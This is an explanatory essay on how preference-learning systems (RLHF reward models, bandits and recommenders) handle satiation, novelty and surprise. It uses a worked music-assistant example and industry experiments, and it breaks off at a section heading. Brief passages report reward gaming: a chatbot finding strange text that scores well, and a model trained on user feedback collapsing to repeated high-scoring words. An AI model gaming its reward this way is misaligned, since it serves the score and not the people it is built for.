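# How preference-learning systems should treat human desires for novelty and surprise

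## Satiation, novelty and surprise, and how machines learn what people want

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons, so that a system can act on it. Streaming services use it to choose the next song or video, and chatbot companies use it to train their models to give answers that people prefer. Most such systems assume that someone who likes something today will like it as much tomorrow. Many human desires don't fit this assumption, because enjoyment fades with repetition and returns after a rest, and some pleasures depend on not knowing what comes next.

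### One listener and her music assistant

Suppose a music assistant picks songs for a listener named Mara and learns from her reactions. In March she discovers a song she loves. The assistant plays it ten times in a week, and she skips it on the tenth play. In April, after a month without it, she hears it in a café and loves it again. Psychologists call this satiation, a drop in enjoyment that comes from repetition and recovers after a rest. If she had still not enjoyed the song in April, or for years afterwards, that would have been a taste change, a change in what she likes that a rest does not undo. On the day of the tenth play, the assistant would see the same single skip in either case.

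Recovery from satiation can be quick or very slow. Epstein and colleagues (2011) served people the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and found no satiation, so a seven-day break was evidently enough. Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) played people the chorus of their favourite song twenty times, and three weeks later their enjoyment had hardly recovered. People also differ in how their enjoyment declines. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat, people whose enjoyment falls steadily and people whose decline sets in fast.

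Hedonic adaptation is the return of a person's feelings towards their usual level after a lasting change in circumstances. Suppose Mara buys an expensive pair of loudspeakers. They improve her overall mood for some weeks, but by summer she is about as cheerful as she was before she bought them. She has not tired of any particular song, and taking a week off from one album would not restore the improvement, because the loudspeakers have become part of her ordinary life.

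Novelty and surprise are easy to run together. Novelty is the property of not having been met before, or not recently. Surprise is a gap between what a person expected and what happened. A new single that Mara's favourite band releases every Friday is novel and expected; a lullaby from her childhood in the middle of a techno set is familiar and surprising. Now suppose the assistant prepares a surprise playlist for her birthday, and a notification that morning lists every track. The songs, their order and her taste are all as they were, yet most of the point has gone. What the notification changed was her knowledge, and a system that scores only songs has nowhere to record that loss. (Theorists have formal measures of surprise, which compare a person's beliefs with what then occurs.)

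### Ratings, clicks and comparisons

The assistant has to infer Mara's enjoyment from her ratings and from her behaviour, such as plays, skips, replays and clicks. It may also ask her which of two songs she prefers. Each of these records a single moment, but systems usually pool them, so a rating of four stars out of five from March is treated in April as if it were still accurate.

Pooled records have other faults. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, point out that what people click on depends on what the current system showed them, and that people with strong opinions are more likely to leave a review. Their main criticism is that even perfectly measuring enjoyment at each moment would not be enough, because enjoyment depends partly on what the person has already consumed. Someone who had pizza for lunch may enjoy it less at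 dinner. Marketing researchers have known a version of this since the 1960s. After controlling for price, product design and promotion, they still find customers switching brands, apparently for the sake of change.

Comparisons need a rule that turns choices into scores. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard one in 1952. Give every option a score $r$. The probability that a person prefers option A to option B is then

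$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If song A has a score of 2 and song B a score of 1, the probability of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability. In practice, a preference-learning system infers the scores from the choices. If Mara picks A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is about 1.

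The formula assumes a fixed preference because it gives each song a single score. Suppose Mara picks her favourite song over a rival nine times in ten when her ears are fresh, but only three times in ten after a week of heavy play. If the data contain equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, the favourite wins 60% of the time, and the fitted scores differ by about 0.4. The formula then predicts 60% every day, which is too low when she is fresh and too high when she is tired of the song. A second listener who is nearly indifferent, and picks the same song six times in ten at any hour, would produce the same scores, so the formula cannot distinguish near-indifference from wanting each song at different times.

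The obvious fix is a history-dependent reward, which depends on what the person has already experienced as well as on the present item. This is mathematically possible, since the score can take last week's listening as an input if there is a record of it.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The same formula lies at the centre of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots on human judgements. Developers start with a language model that can already write passable answers. For each prompt $x$ they sample two answers, and a rater chooses the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. From many such choices they train a reward model, a learned function $r(x,y)$ that scores outputs by how much people are predicted to prefer them. It is usually a language model that outputs a single number in place of text. Training lowers the loss

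$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

which is about 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so each comparison pushes the two scores towards the order the rater gave. In the last stage the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm maximises

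$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without it, training tends to find strange text that happens to score well.

Some interfaces collect finer judgements. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that almost everyone still reduces the data to a chosen and a rejected answer for training and keeps the ratings separately.

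Lambert also questions the theoretical basis for representing human wants as one number, a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under the theorem, a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, and that preferences "drift during and after labeling". This describes raters fairly, but satiation is a milder problem than drift. It follows a pattern, so a system could in principle forecast it. It also doesn't have to violate the axioms. If Mara ranks whole weeks of listening, she can want variety and still be consistent. Her preferences appear inconsistent when someone scores her songs one at a time.

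Chatbot training takes in some history, because the prompt can include earlier turns of a conversation, but it normally leaves out a user's longer experience. A rater who reads one prompt and two answers has not read two hundred earlier answers in the same cheerful style, so has had no chance to tire of it. Raters may also lean towards familiar, predictable text when quality is equal, a tendency known as typicality bias.

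### The bandit problem

Unlike a questionnaire for raters, a recommender has to choose what to show people while it learns what they like. The standard formulation is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. At each step the recommender picks one option, or "arm", and observes only that option's reward. It therefore has to divide its choices between what has worked so far and exploration, which means showing a person something whose appeal is uncertain, to learn about their tastes or widen them.

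In the classical version, as Liu and colleagues note, each arm's rewards come from a fixed but unknown distribution. This assumes that the listener's preferences are stable. Averaging then makes sense, because the more often the recommender has played a song, the better the song's average reward predicts the reward from the next play.

Satiation can make a song's average score a poor guide to how much a listener will enjoy the next play. Suppose a recommender already knows that song B gives Mara a steady 6 out of 10, and that song A, played repeatedly, gives her 9, 9, 8, 6, 4, 3 and then 2. If it always plays the song with the higher average, it plays A all seven times, because A's average is still 6.5 after the sixth play. Mara would have enjoyed B more from the fifth play onwards. After the seventh play, A's average drops to about 5.9 and the recommender switches to B. A month's rest may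 bring A back to 9, but the recommender stays with B because A's stored average doesn't change while the song goes unplayed. Practical bandit algorithms occasionally retry neglected options, so they would eventually return to A, but they time the retry by statistical uncertainty rather than by the length of the rest. Liu and colleagues instead give each option a satiation level that rises with plays and decays with disuse.

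### How far people adapt

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed the "hedonic treadmill", the idea that people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral. Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested it in 1978. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents, and asked each to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The winners also reported less pleasure than the comparison group from ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend (3.33 against 3.82).

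Psychologists long cited these figures as proof that people adapt to nearly anything. An influential 1984 review by the psychologist Ed Diener described the winners as no happier than normal controls and quadriplegics as no less happy, according to Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on subjective well-being. The data never supported the claim about quadriplegics. In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon went back to the 1978 numbers and put the gap between the injured group and the comparison group at about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large.

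The claim about lottery winners has weakened too. Kim and Oswald (2020), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, criticise the 1978 sample as tiny and poorly matched, with 32% of the winners having no educational qualifications, against 18% of the comparison group. They also found a flaw in later studies. People who win more have usually bought more tickets, and that spending hides some of the benefit of winning. In a survey of 5,626 older Singaporeans, players had spent an average of 1,687 Singapore dollars on tickets over a year and won 353. Winnings had no detectable relation to life satisfaction until Kim and Oswald included spending in the analysis, after which larger winnings went with higher satisfaction. Oswald and Winkelmann, in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, used German data that follow the same people over time and reached a similar result, with the clearest effects for big wins.

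Large surveys of that kind give the best evidence on adaptation because they follow people both before and after an event. On average, Germans who married were briefly more satisfied with their lives, then returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers recovered almost completely, but it took about eight years. People certified as fully disabled reported life satisfaction 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level, with little sign of adaptation over the following years, although Replication Index cautions that many of them were old and already in declining health. Diener and colleagues thought unemployment had a lasting effect even on people who found new work, but in the later evidence that Replication Index reviews, satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and mostly recovers when they find a new job. This is hard to reconcile with a hedonic treadmill, because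 people do not get used to being unemployed.

Individuals vary widely around the average. Diener and colleagues report that people differed almost as much in how much their satisfaction changed after marriage as in how satisfied they were to begin with. Some stayed happier for years and others ended up lastingly worse off.

People's ratings also depend on what they are asked to rate. In a randomised experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families received prefabricated houses to replace their shacks. Their satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed up, but the rise in their satisfaction with life as a whole disappeared within about 28 months. A system that asked only about life as a whole would conclude that the houses had stopped mattering. Replication Index distinguishes two processes that a flat score can hide. The emotion may have faded, or the person may feel that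 things are better and have raised her standards to match. If Mara still gives her assistant four stars after two years of improvements, her rating does not show which of these happened.

### Boredom, wanting and liking

Satiation lowers the pleasure of a particular thing, while boredom is an unpleasant state that pushes a person to find something else. *In search of boredom*, by Danckert and Elpidorou, describes boredom as a signal that someone has left the range of mental engagement they want to be in, whether because the task is too easy, too hard or apparently pointless. The push can be strong enough that, in one experiment, many people left alone in an empty room with only their thoughts gave themselves electric shocks they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. In another experiment, people sat in either a bare room or a room with a half-finished Lego puzzle and other diversions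 they were not allowed to touch, and those with the forbidden diversions reported more boredom.

Danckert and Elpidorou think a desire for novelty explains only part of boredom. Some evidence supports the link, since people bored by a run of pleasant images tend to choose unpleasant ones next, and people bored by unpleasant images tend to choose pleasant ones. But a lecture in a foreign language can be very dull despite its novelty, and a regular family meal with almost no novelty need not bore anybody. So if Mara skips three songs in a row, playing less familiar music may be the wrong response. She may want something she can follow, or to stop listening and do something else.

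Research on the brain points to a further weakness of skips and plays as evidence. Wanting is the drive to seek an experience, liking is the pleasure it gives, and one can change without the other. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount how they came to separate the two. Most neuroscientists in the 1980s believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and colleagues destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in certain regions of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward, but when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no more signs of enjoying it than before. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give sweet drinks normal ratings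 even when they are apathetic about getting them.

In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but the records showed that they pressed the cocaine button more. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, adds that the brain circuits for liking are small and fragile while those for wanting are large and robust, which may be why intense desires are more common than intense pleasures. These results show that seeking something out does not prove that a person enjoys it, though they do not establish that wanting and liking separate in the same way when people listen to music. A system that trains on plays and clicks may be learning what Mara is drawn to while her enjoyment stays the same or falls. The most serious version of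 this concern is escalation, in which a system supplies stronger or more extreme stimuli over time and the person comes to need them for the same effect.

### Five views of what a system should do

One view is that the system should use a real-time reward, which scores each moment by the person's response at that moment, so that it changes what it offers when their interest fades. A second is that it should model satiation explicitly and plan ahead, holding back a favourite now so that the person enjoys it more later. A third is that surprise is a preference about what a person learns and when, which no score for the items alone can capture. A fourth is that the system should preserve boredom, because it usefully prompts people to move on, and should favour novelty that teaches the person something over novelty that is merely different. A fifth is that the system should provide the mix of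 familiar and new that the person endorses on reflection, and limit how far it shapes their tastes along the way.

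## Following how the person responds in the moment

Most deployed recommenders rely on real-time reward. If Mara tires of a song, she skips it, the skip lowers the song's predicted score, and something else plays. Nobody has to work out in advance how fast she tires of a song or how much variety is good for her.

A good argument for this approach is that it doesn't rely on a general theory of novelty. People differ in how fast their enjoyment fades and recovers, so any such theory will be wrong about many of them, and a system that plans around a wrong theory could withhold a song for weeks before anyone notices. Under real-time reward, Mara can correct a wrong guess in a few seconds with one tap. The system also doesn't need to know why she skipped. Whether she is temporarily tired of the song or her taste has changed for good, the right response this evening is to play something else. The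 decision also stays with her. If she wants the same album on repeat while she does her tax return, the assistant plays it. A system designed to protect her future enjoyment might refuse, which many people would find paternalistic.

Critics reply that such a reward can give a system an incentive to change people, and that people often keep using things they don't enjoy. The view also depends on the factual claims that these systems correct themselves quickly and that following people's responses gives them enough novelty.

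### How quickly the system adapts

The recommenders that respond fastest use sequence models, which predict a person's next action from their recent ones. Such a model can learn that three skips in one genre usually mean the listener wants a different genre, without anyone programming that rule. *TransAct* (2023) reports that after Pinterest added a sequence model to its ranking system, people hid fewer posts and spent more time on the site. But the recommendations also became less diverse, because the model had learned to serve short-term interests. The engagement gains also faded, so the model needed frequent retraining. The engineers recovered some of the diversity by hiding a random stretch of the latest actions from the model, which made it rely more on older ones. Its successor, *TransAct V2* (2025), combines recent actions with a user's lifelong history.

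So faster adaptation can mean less novelty. If Mara has just enjoyed three techno tracks, the most responsive thing to play is more techno.

Recommendations may also adapt more slowly than people think. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok, found that recommendations did not reflect what a user had just done. It also found that users liked changes of topic and that their interests never settled. These findings support the idea that people want variety, but not the claim that every skip quickly corrects the feed.

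### Where the novelty comes from

When a listener skips a song, the system can rule out that song but still has to choose the next one from millions. If it always falls back on what has worked before, its range narrows. Engineers at Facebook (2020) illustrated the problem with urns of coloured balls. In a Pólya urn, whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour, so colours that come up early become more likely. They argued that a recommender that worked this way would engage people heavily at first and then bore them. An urn that drifts towards equal numbers of every colour preserves variety, but a recommender built that way would fail to engage people in the short run because it would show them too little of what they already like.

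One way to add novelty is an exploration bonus. In a standard method called the upper confidence bound, the system picks the option with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the option's average reward so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries. Suppose that after 100 plays song A has averaged 0.7 over 80 plays and song B has averaged 0.5 over 20. Their totals are about 1.04 and 1.18, so B plays next despite its lower average.

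Thompson sampling, another common method, draws a random plausible value for each option and picks the highest. How much it explores depends on its starting estimates for untried items. Zhao (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, points out that the usual starting estimate gives every new item an average success rate of 50%. If the best established item succeeds 10% of the time, a new one will beat it in about 90% of draws, and users will see a lot of weak material. Zhao's method lets the platform choose the probability that a new item beats the best established one. Neither method accounts for how long an item has rested, so a month's break does little to make the system retry a song that Mara has heard five hundred times.

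Diversity re-ranking works on the whole list. After the system has scored each item separately, a further step chooses a set whose members are good and unlike one another. A popular method, the determinantal point process, gives a set $S$ a probability proportional to $\det(L_S)$, where $L$ is a table built from the items' quality and similarity. For two items with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$, the determinant is

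$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

Two songs of quality 3 with a similarity of 0.9 score about 15. Replacing one with a song of quality 2 that has a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the score to about 36, so the more varied pair wins even though one of its songs is worse.

In April 2026, He, He and colleagues reported on Pinterest's engineering blog that when they removed this kind of step, users saved more posts on the first day, but the effect had turned negative by the second week. In a test that removed the determinantal method, a measure of time spent fell by more than 2% after the first week. They add that people who see a narrower feed produce narrower data, which trains the system to narrow the feed further. *From Features to Transformers* (2025) reports a similar test at LinkedIn, in which removing all the feed's diversity rules cut daily active users by 0.18%.

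The Pinterest result is a problem for real-time reward, because anyone who judged the feed by first-day saves would have removed the diversity step and made the service worse. Tracking responses over weeks would be sensible, but it means no longer scoring each moment by the response at that moment. Pinterest's engineers had to decide separately that variety mattered.

More diversity can also make a service worse. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) describes a ten-day test on about 400,000 users in which re-ranking raised a diversity score by 12.1% and cut the click rate from 0.54% to 0.34%. A version without personalised relevance scores gained only 2% more diversity and lost another 14% of clicks. Ten days is barely long enough to detect a delayed benefit like Pinterest's, but such a benefit would have to be large to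 offset a fall of more than a third in the click rate.

### Google's experiments on exploration

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, asked which kinds of novelty help. They worked on a commercial platform with billions of users, where a reinforcement-learning system chose from 10 million items. They measured diversity by how much the items in a set differed, and novelty by how few users had consumed an item, which is closer to obscurity. They counted an item as serendipitous if it was both unexpected and useful, meaning that it belonged to a topic absent from the user's history and the user responded well to it. An item can meet this definition without surprising the user, because the system's record of her history may be incomplete. Mara, for example, may have loved jazz for years on another service.

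They tried three changes. Entropy regularisation added a term to the objective that pushed the system to spread its recommendations more evenly, with a strength $\alpha$. A discovery bonus multiplied the reward whenever a recommendation uncovered a new interest, by a factor of 4 in the live test. Because the bonus multiplies, an unfamiliar item that the user ignores still earns nothing, whereas an added bonus would reward strangeness for its own sake. The last change marked past discoveries in the user's history, so that the system could follow them up. Tests on logged data gave these figures:

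| System | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Entropy, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 |
| Entropy, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Discovery bonus | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Discovery bonus with marker | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

In live tests, entropy regularisation did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of user enjoyment, and the stronger setting did slightly worse. The discovery bonus improved that measure. Over six weeks, users who received it engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap kept growing. Adding the marker brought people back on more days and turned more casual users (active on one to four days in a fortnight) into highly active ones. Chen and colleagues show the sizes of these gains only in charts.

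They infer that serendipity matters more than variety in itself. Lower accuracy does not fully explain why the entropy versions failed, because the weaker one was as accurate as the discovery bonus and still brought no significant gain. The kind of discovery also mattered, since the main measure did not change when the bonus went to unfamiliar content providers instead of unfamiliar topics. The outcomes all measure use, though, so they can show that the platform benefits when a casual user becomes a heavy one, but not whether that user is better off.

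The discovery bonus's definition of a new topic also weakens the claim that such systems need no theory of novelty. In the live test, a topic counted as new if the user had not engaged with it for seven days. If Mara loved a genre last month but hasn't listened to it since, its return earns the same bonus as a genre she has never heard. The engineers had in effect chosen the same seven-day recovery period from satiation for every user.

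Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Value of Exploration*, studied a benefit of exploration that ordinary A/B tests miss. These tests randomly assign users to the old system or the new one, and they often show that exploration has neutral or negative effects on engagement. One reason is that both groups share a catalogue, so a good new item discovered through the exploring group soon reaches the other group too. Su and colleagues therefore divided the items between the groups as well as the users. With exploration, more items reached an audience, and in a separate test, randomly removing part of the catalogue reduced the number of satisfied daily users. This gives the system a different reason to play Mara a song she finds dull, which is to learn whether other people would like it.

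More recent Google systems use language models to suggest unfamiliar topics. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained such a model directly on users' responses with RLHF. Within 5,000 training steps, the share of correctly formatted answers fell from over 99% to 2%, and the model kept proposing a few high-scoring words, such as "cat" and "toys". The version that worked preserves novelty by using a separate model, not trained on users' responses, to generate five times as many suggestions as the system needs. A second model, trained on the responses of many users, selects among them. In live tests, people responded better to what they saw and took up more interests, though they saw slightly less unfamiliar material.

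*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that writes a short description of each user's interests and adds related new ones. In a live test lasting more than 30 days, watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04%, and active users rose by 0.03%. These changes are very small for any one person but add up across billions of users. Videos from the new interests received 40.91% fewer impressions than videos from established ones but were 13.6% more likely to be watched when shown. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking system undervalues novelty. They may be right, but the ranking system had already filtered the unfamiliar videos more harshly, so the ones it showed may simply have been the best of them.

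Language models don't always broaden what people see. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) found that lists based on profiles written by a language model were each about 4% more diverse than lists based on a simple average of the user's history, but scored 18 to 20% lower on obscurity, meaning they favored more popular titles. Across all users, the system also recommended a much narrower range of titles.

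### How much novelty is enough

In April 2026 Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, argued that each user has a limit, beyond which further exploration stops helping. If $E$ is the amount of exploration and $U_u$ a measure of benefit to user $u$, the user is saturated when

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[U_u \mid E_u = E]}{\partial E} \le 0$$

At this point, a little more exploration would bring no further expected benefit. The researchers looked for it in two public datasets, one of about a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users and the other of about 19 million plays by 1,000 listeners on the music service Last.fm. For each user, they generated recommendations with four standard models, measured how evenly each list spread across categories, and sorted the lists from least to most varied. Their main measure of benefit was the hit rate, or how often a list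 included the item the person chose next.

On Last.fm, the hit rate of BPR-MF, a fairly conservative model that infers tastes from patterns across users, fell steadily as variety rose. A neural model improved at first and then levelled off. Recommending the most popular items gave erratic results, and LightGCN, which works on the network of users and items, stayed near zero throughout. The MovieLens curves were flatter, with small early gains that soon stopped. In both datasets many users reached their limit early, and on MovieLens those with short histories reached it sooner than those with long ones. Ayiku and colleagues conclude that giving everyone the same amount of novelty disadvantages newer users.

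The data are too weak to support that conclusion because nobody in the study saw the recommendations. Suppose a model would have offered Mara a Malian guitarist she would have adored, but she played her usual techno that evening. The test would count the recommendation as a miss. Hit rate rewards a system for predicting what people did without its help, so it undercounts the value of showing them something they would not have found.

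No one assigned the amount of exploration either. It varied because the models produced more varied lists for some people and moments than for others. A model that predicts someone's preferences poorly may well spread its recommendations across many categories and also get more of them wrong. More varied lists would then fail more often even if users tolerated any amount of novelty.

Noise is a further problem for the finding about short histories. Ayiku and colleagues place a user's limit at the first step where the hit rate fails to rise. Suppose more exploration truly doubles someone's hit rate, from 10% to 20%, and the data contain four recommendations at each level. By chance alone, the second level will do no better than the first about 56% of the time, and the method will classify the user as saturated. With 400 recommendations at each level, that would almost never happen. People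 with short histories would therefore appear to saturate early even if they enjoyed novelty as much as everyone else. The definition of saturation is also very broad, since it includes falling, flat and unstable curves. It even includes LightGCN's near-zero hit rate on Last.fm, which may only show that the model predicts badly.

Other evidence on newer users is mixed. *Beyond Relevance* (2025) found a similar pattern, but its 300 users were simulated. Among them, 62.3% of short-history users preferred exploration off in one setting, and 60.8% of long-history users preferred it on. In the 2025 Google experiment, active users took up more new interests than others. In the 2026 experiment, casual users accounted for most of the gain in satisfied watch time. That result doesn't flatly contradict Ayiku and colleagues, because the system excluded people with too little viewing history, and casual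 users may have gained from better recommendations of things they already liked.

A better test would randomly give people different amounts of exploration and follow them for long enough to see delayed effects. The closest so far is the entropy experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the weaker setting brought no significant gain and the stronger one did slightly worse. That is decent evidence that indiscriminate variety has a limit, but the result is an average over users, so the limit for any one of them remains unknown. According to *PCap* (2026), Facebook Marketplace already personalises the amount of variety by setting diversity caps based on how varied each user's past engagement has been. But if Mara's assistant has played her little except techno, her history will suggest that she wants little else.

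## Modelling satiation and planning around it

A recommender that follows Mara's responses learns that she has tired of a song only when she skips it, and it has no particular reason to bring the song back a month later. On another view, enjoyment fades and recovers in a fairly regular way, so a recommender can plan for both. If it can estimate how fast Mara tires of a song and how long she needs to recover, it can stop playing the song before she skips it and bring it back when she is ready to hear it again.

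The attraction of this view is that, by her own ratings, she gets more enjoyment from the same songs, and only the timing changes.

### A model of tiring and recovering

The satiation level that Liu and colleagues give each option follows a simple rule. For any one song,

$$s_t = g\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}), \qquad \text{reward}_t = b - k\,s_t$$

Here $t$ counts turns, and $s_t$ is how tired Mara is of the song at turn $t$. The term $u_{t-1}$ is 1 if the assistant played the song on the previous turn and 0 otherwise. The share of her satiation that carries over from one turn to the next is $g$, which is between 0 and 1, so a low $g$ means quick recovery. The base reward $b$ is her reward from the song when it is fresh, and $k$ is how much each unit of satiation reduces that reward. Every song has its own $g$, $k$ and $b$, and satiation starts at zero. The full model also adds random noise to the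 satiation level. Liu and colleagues call this problem a rebounding bandit, because a song's reward rebounds when the assistant stops playing it.

Suppose $g$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 4 for two songs, with base rewards of 10 for song A and 7 for song B. On turn 1, A gives 10. If the assistant plays A again, its satiation on turn 2 is 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5, and the reward is 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8. On turn 3 the satiation is 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75 and the reward is 7. If the assistant plays B on turn 2 instead, Mara gets 7 for that turn, but A's satiation falls to 0.5 × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25 by turn 3, and A then gives 9. Carrying on for six turns gives these results:

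| Turn | Always A | Alternating | A-A-B repeated | Best song now | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 10 | A 10 | A 10 | A 10 | A 10 |
| 2 | A 8 | B 7 | A 8 | A 8 | B 7 |
| 3 | A 7 | A 9 | B 7 | A 7 | A 9 |
| 4 | A 6.5 | B 6 | A 8.5 | B 7 | A 7.5 |
| 5 | A 6.25 | A 8.75 | A 7.25 | A 8.25 | B 6.5 |
| 6 | A 6.125 | B 5.75 | B 6.5 | A 7.125 | A 8.375 |
| Total | 43.875 | 46.5 | 47.25 | 47.375 | 48.375 |

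Alternating A and B beats playing A every time, even though B is the worse song, and repeating A-A-B does better still. The best of the 64 possible sequences is A-B-A-A-B-A. It repeats the same three-turn cycle as A-A-B from a different starting point, so both plans would average 7.29 per turn over a long run.

The total is the sum of the base rewards minus a penalty for every pair of turns on which the assistant plays the same song. The penalty is $k\,g^d$, where $d$ is the number of turns from one play to the other. In this example, it is 2 points for plays on neighbouring turns, 1 point for plays two turns apart, and half a point for plays three turns apart. Good planning therefore means playing the better song often but spacing out its plays.

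### When the best song now is good enough

The "best song now" column in the table follows what computer scientists call a greedy rule. On each turn, the assistant plays whichever song would give the most at that moment, without considering later turns. (On turn 3 the songs tie at 7, and the table breaks the tie in favour of A.)

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the version without noise, the greedy rule is optimal if all items have the same $g$, $k$ and base reward. It then plays the items in rotation, which the assistant can do without knowing $g$ or $k$. If B also had a base reward of 10, the greedy rule would alternate and earn 55.5 over six turns, against 43.875 for one song on repeat. Mara has no taste for change and the assistant has no diversity rule, yet she hears a varied playlist because the song she has just heard is always the one she is most tired of. This suggests another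 explanation for the brand switching that marketing researchers attribute to a liking for change, since people who pick what they will enjoy most each time would switch too.

The proof fails when the items differ. In a small version of the paper's counterexample, $g$ is 0.5, $k$ is 1, and there are four turns. The weaker song has a base reward of 5 and the stronger one 5.875. Played repeatedly, the stronger song gives 5.875, 5.375, 5.125 and then 5. Its reward never drops below the weaker song's, so the greedy rule can play it every turn, for a total of 21.375. Playing the weaker song on the third turn lowers that turn's reward by 0.125, but the stronger song then recovers to 5.5 for the last turn, and the total rises to 21.75.

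Planning a few turns ahead fixes most of this. Liu and colleagues study a rule that plans a fixed number of turns, plays them, and then plans the next batch. With songs A and B, planning two turns at a time earns 48.125, and planning three at a time finds the best sequence. Computing time rises quickly as plans get longer. In a simulation with five items and 30 turns, computing the full plan took 1,610 seconds, while every plan made in batches of up to 15 turns took less than two seconds and earned a similar total. With 100 turns, the solver had not established the best plan after 24 hours.

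Planning ahead adds little in the example with songs A and B. In the long run, the greedy rule settles into A-A-A-B and averages 7.12 per turn, compared with 7.29 for A-A-B and 6 for A alone. Most of the improvement over playing only A comes from knowing that A's value recovers when it isn't played, which ordinary real-time recommenders don't take into account.

A wrong estimate of satiation can lose more points than planning gains. Suppose Mara is someone whose enjoyment stays flat. Playing A six times would earn 60 points, and the "best plan" would earn 54. Planning around satiation that doesn't exist loses six points, while planning correctly around real satiation gained one point over the greedy rule.

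The best timing also depends on when the planner assumes the schedule ends. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) studies how to schedule repeated showings of an advertisement. Its penalty for closely spaced showings has the same form as the pair costs above, and it adds a benefit from repeated exposure that depends only on the number of showings. Even spacing is nearly optimal when viewers forget past showings quickly. If they forget slowly, the best schedule bunches showings at the start and end, because a showing at either end has neighbours on only one side. That works only if nothing happens after the schedule ends. A music assistant that planned each evening separately could likewise finish every night with Mara's favourite and leave her tired of it at the start of the next day.

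### Putting the history into the state

Standard planning theory can handle satiation, even though the same song earns different rewards on different days, if the system describes the situation fully enough. The standard framework, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule for what state comes next. The current state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. "Mara is about to hear a song" is therefore not enough, and the state has to record something like "Mara last heard A two turns ago, when satiation was already taking 2 points off it."

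Liu and colleagues store two numbers for each song. One, $x$, is the number of points satiation took off the last time the song played, and the other, $n$, is the number of turns since then. The expected reward from playing it now is

$$b - g^{\,n}(x + k)$$

After the sequence A-A-B, song A has $x = 2$ and $n = 2$, so playing it gives 10 − 0.25 × (2 + 4) = 8.5, which matches the fourth turn in the table. The reward depends on history, but the rule for computing it never changes. When Mara skips the song in March and loves it in April, she shows one stable preference in two different states. Any method that can plan in a Markov decision process can therefore, in principle, plan around satiation.

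The drawback is the number of possible histories, since five songs over 30 turns allow about 9 × 10²⁰ sequences. This is why planning in short batches matters. The state is also partly hidden. Random changes in Mara's satiation between plays show up only when the song next comes on, and the assistant underestimates her satiation when it doesn't know about a play, such as the one in the café.

### Learning how fast someone tires

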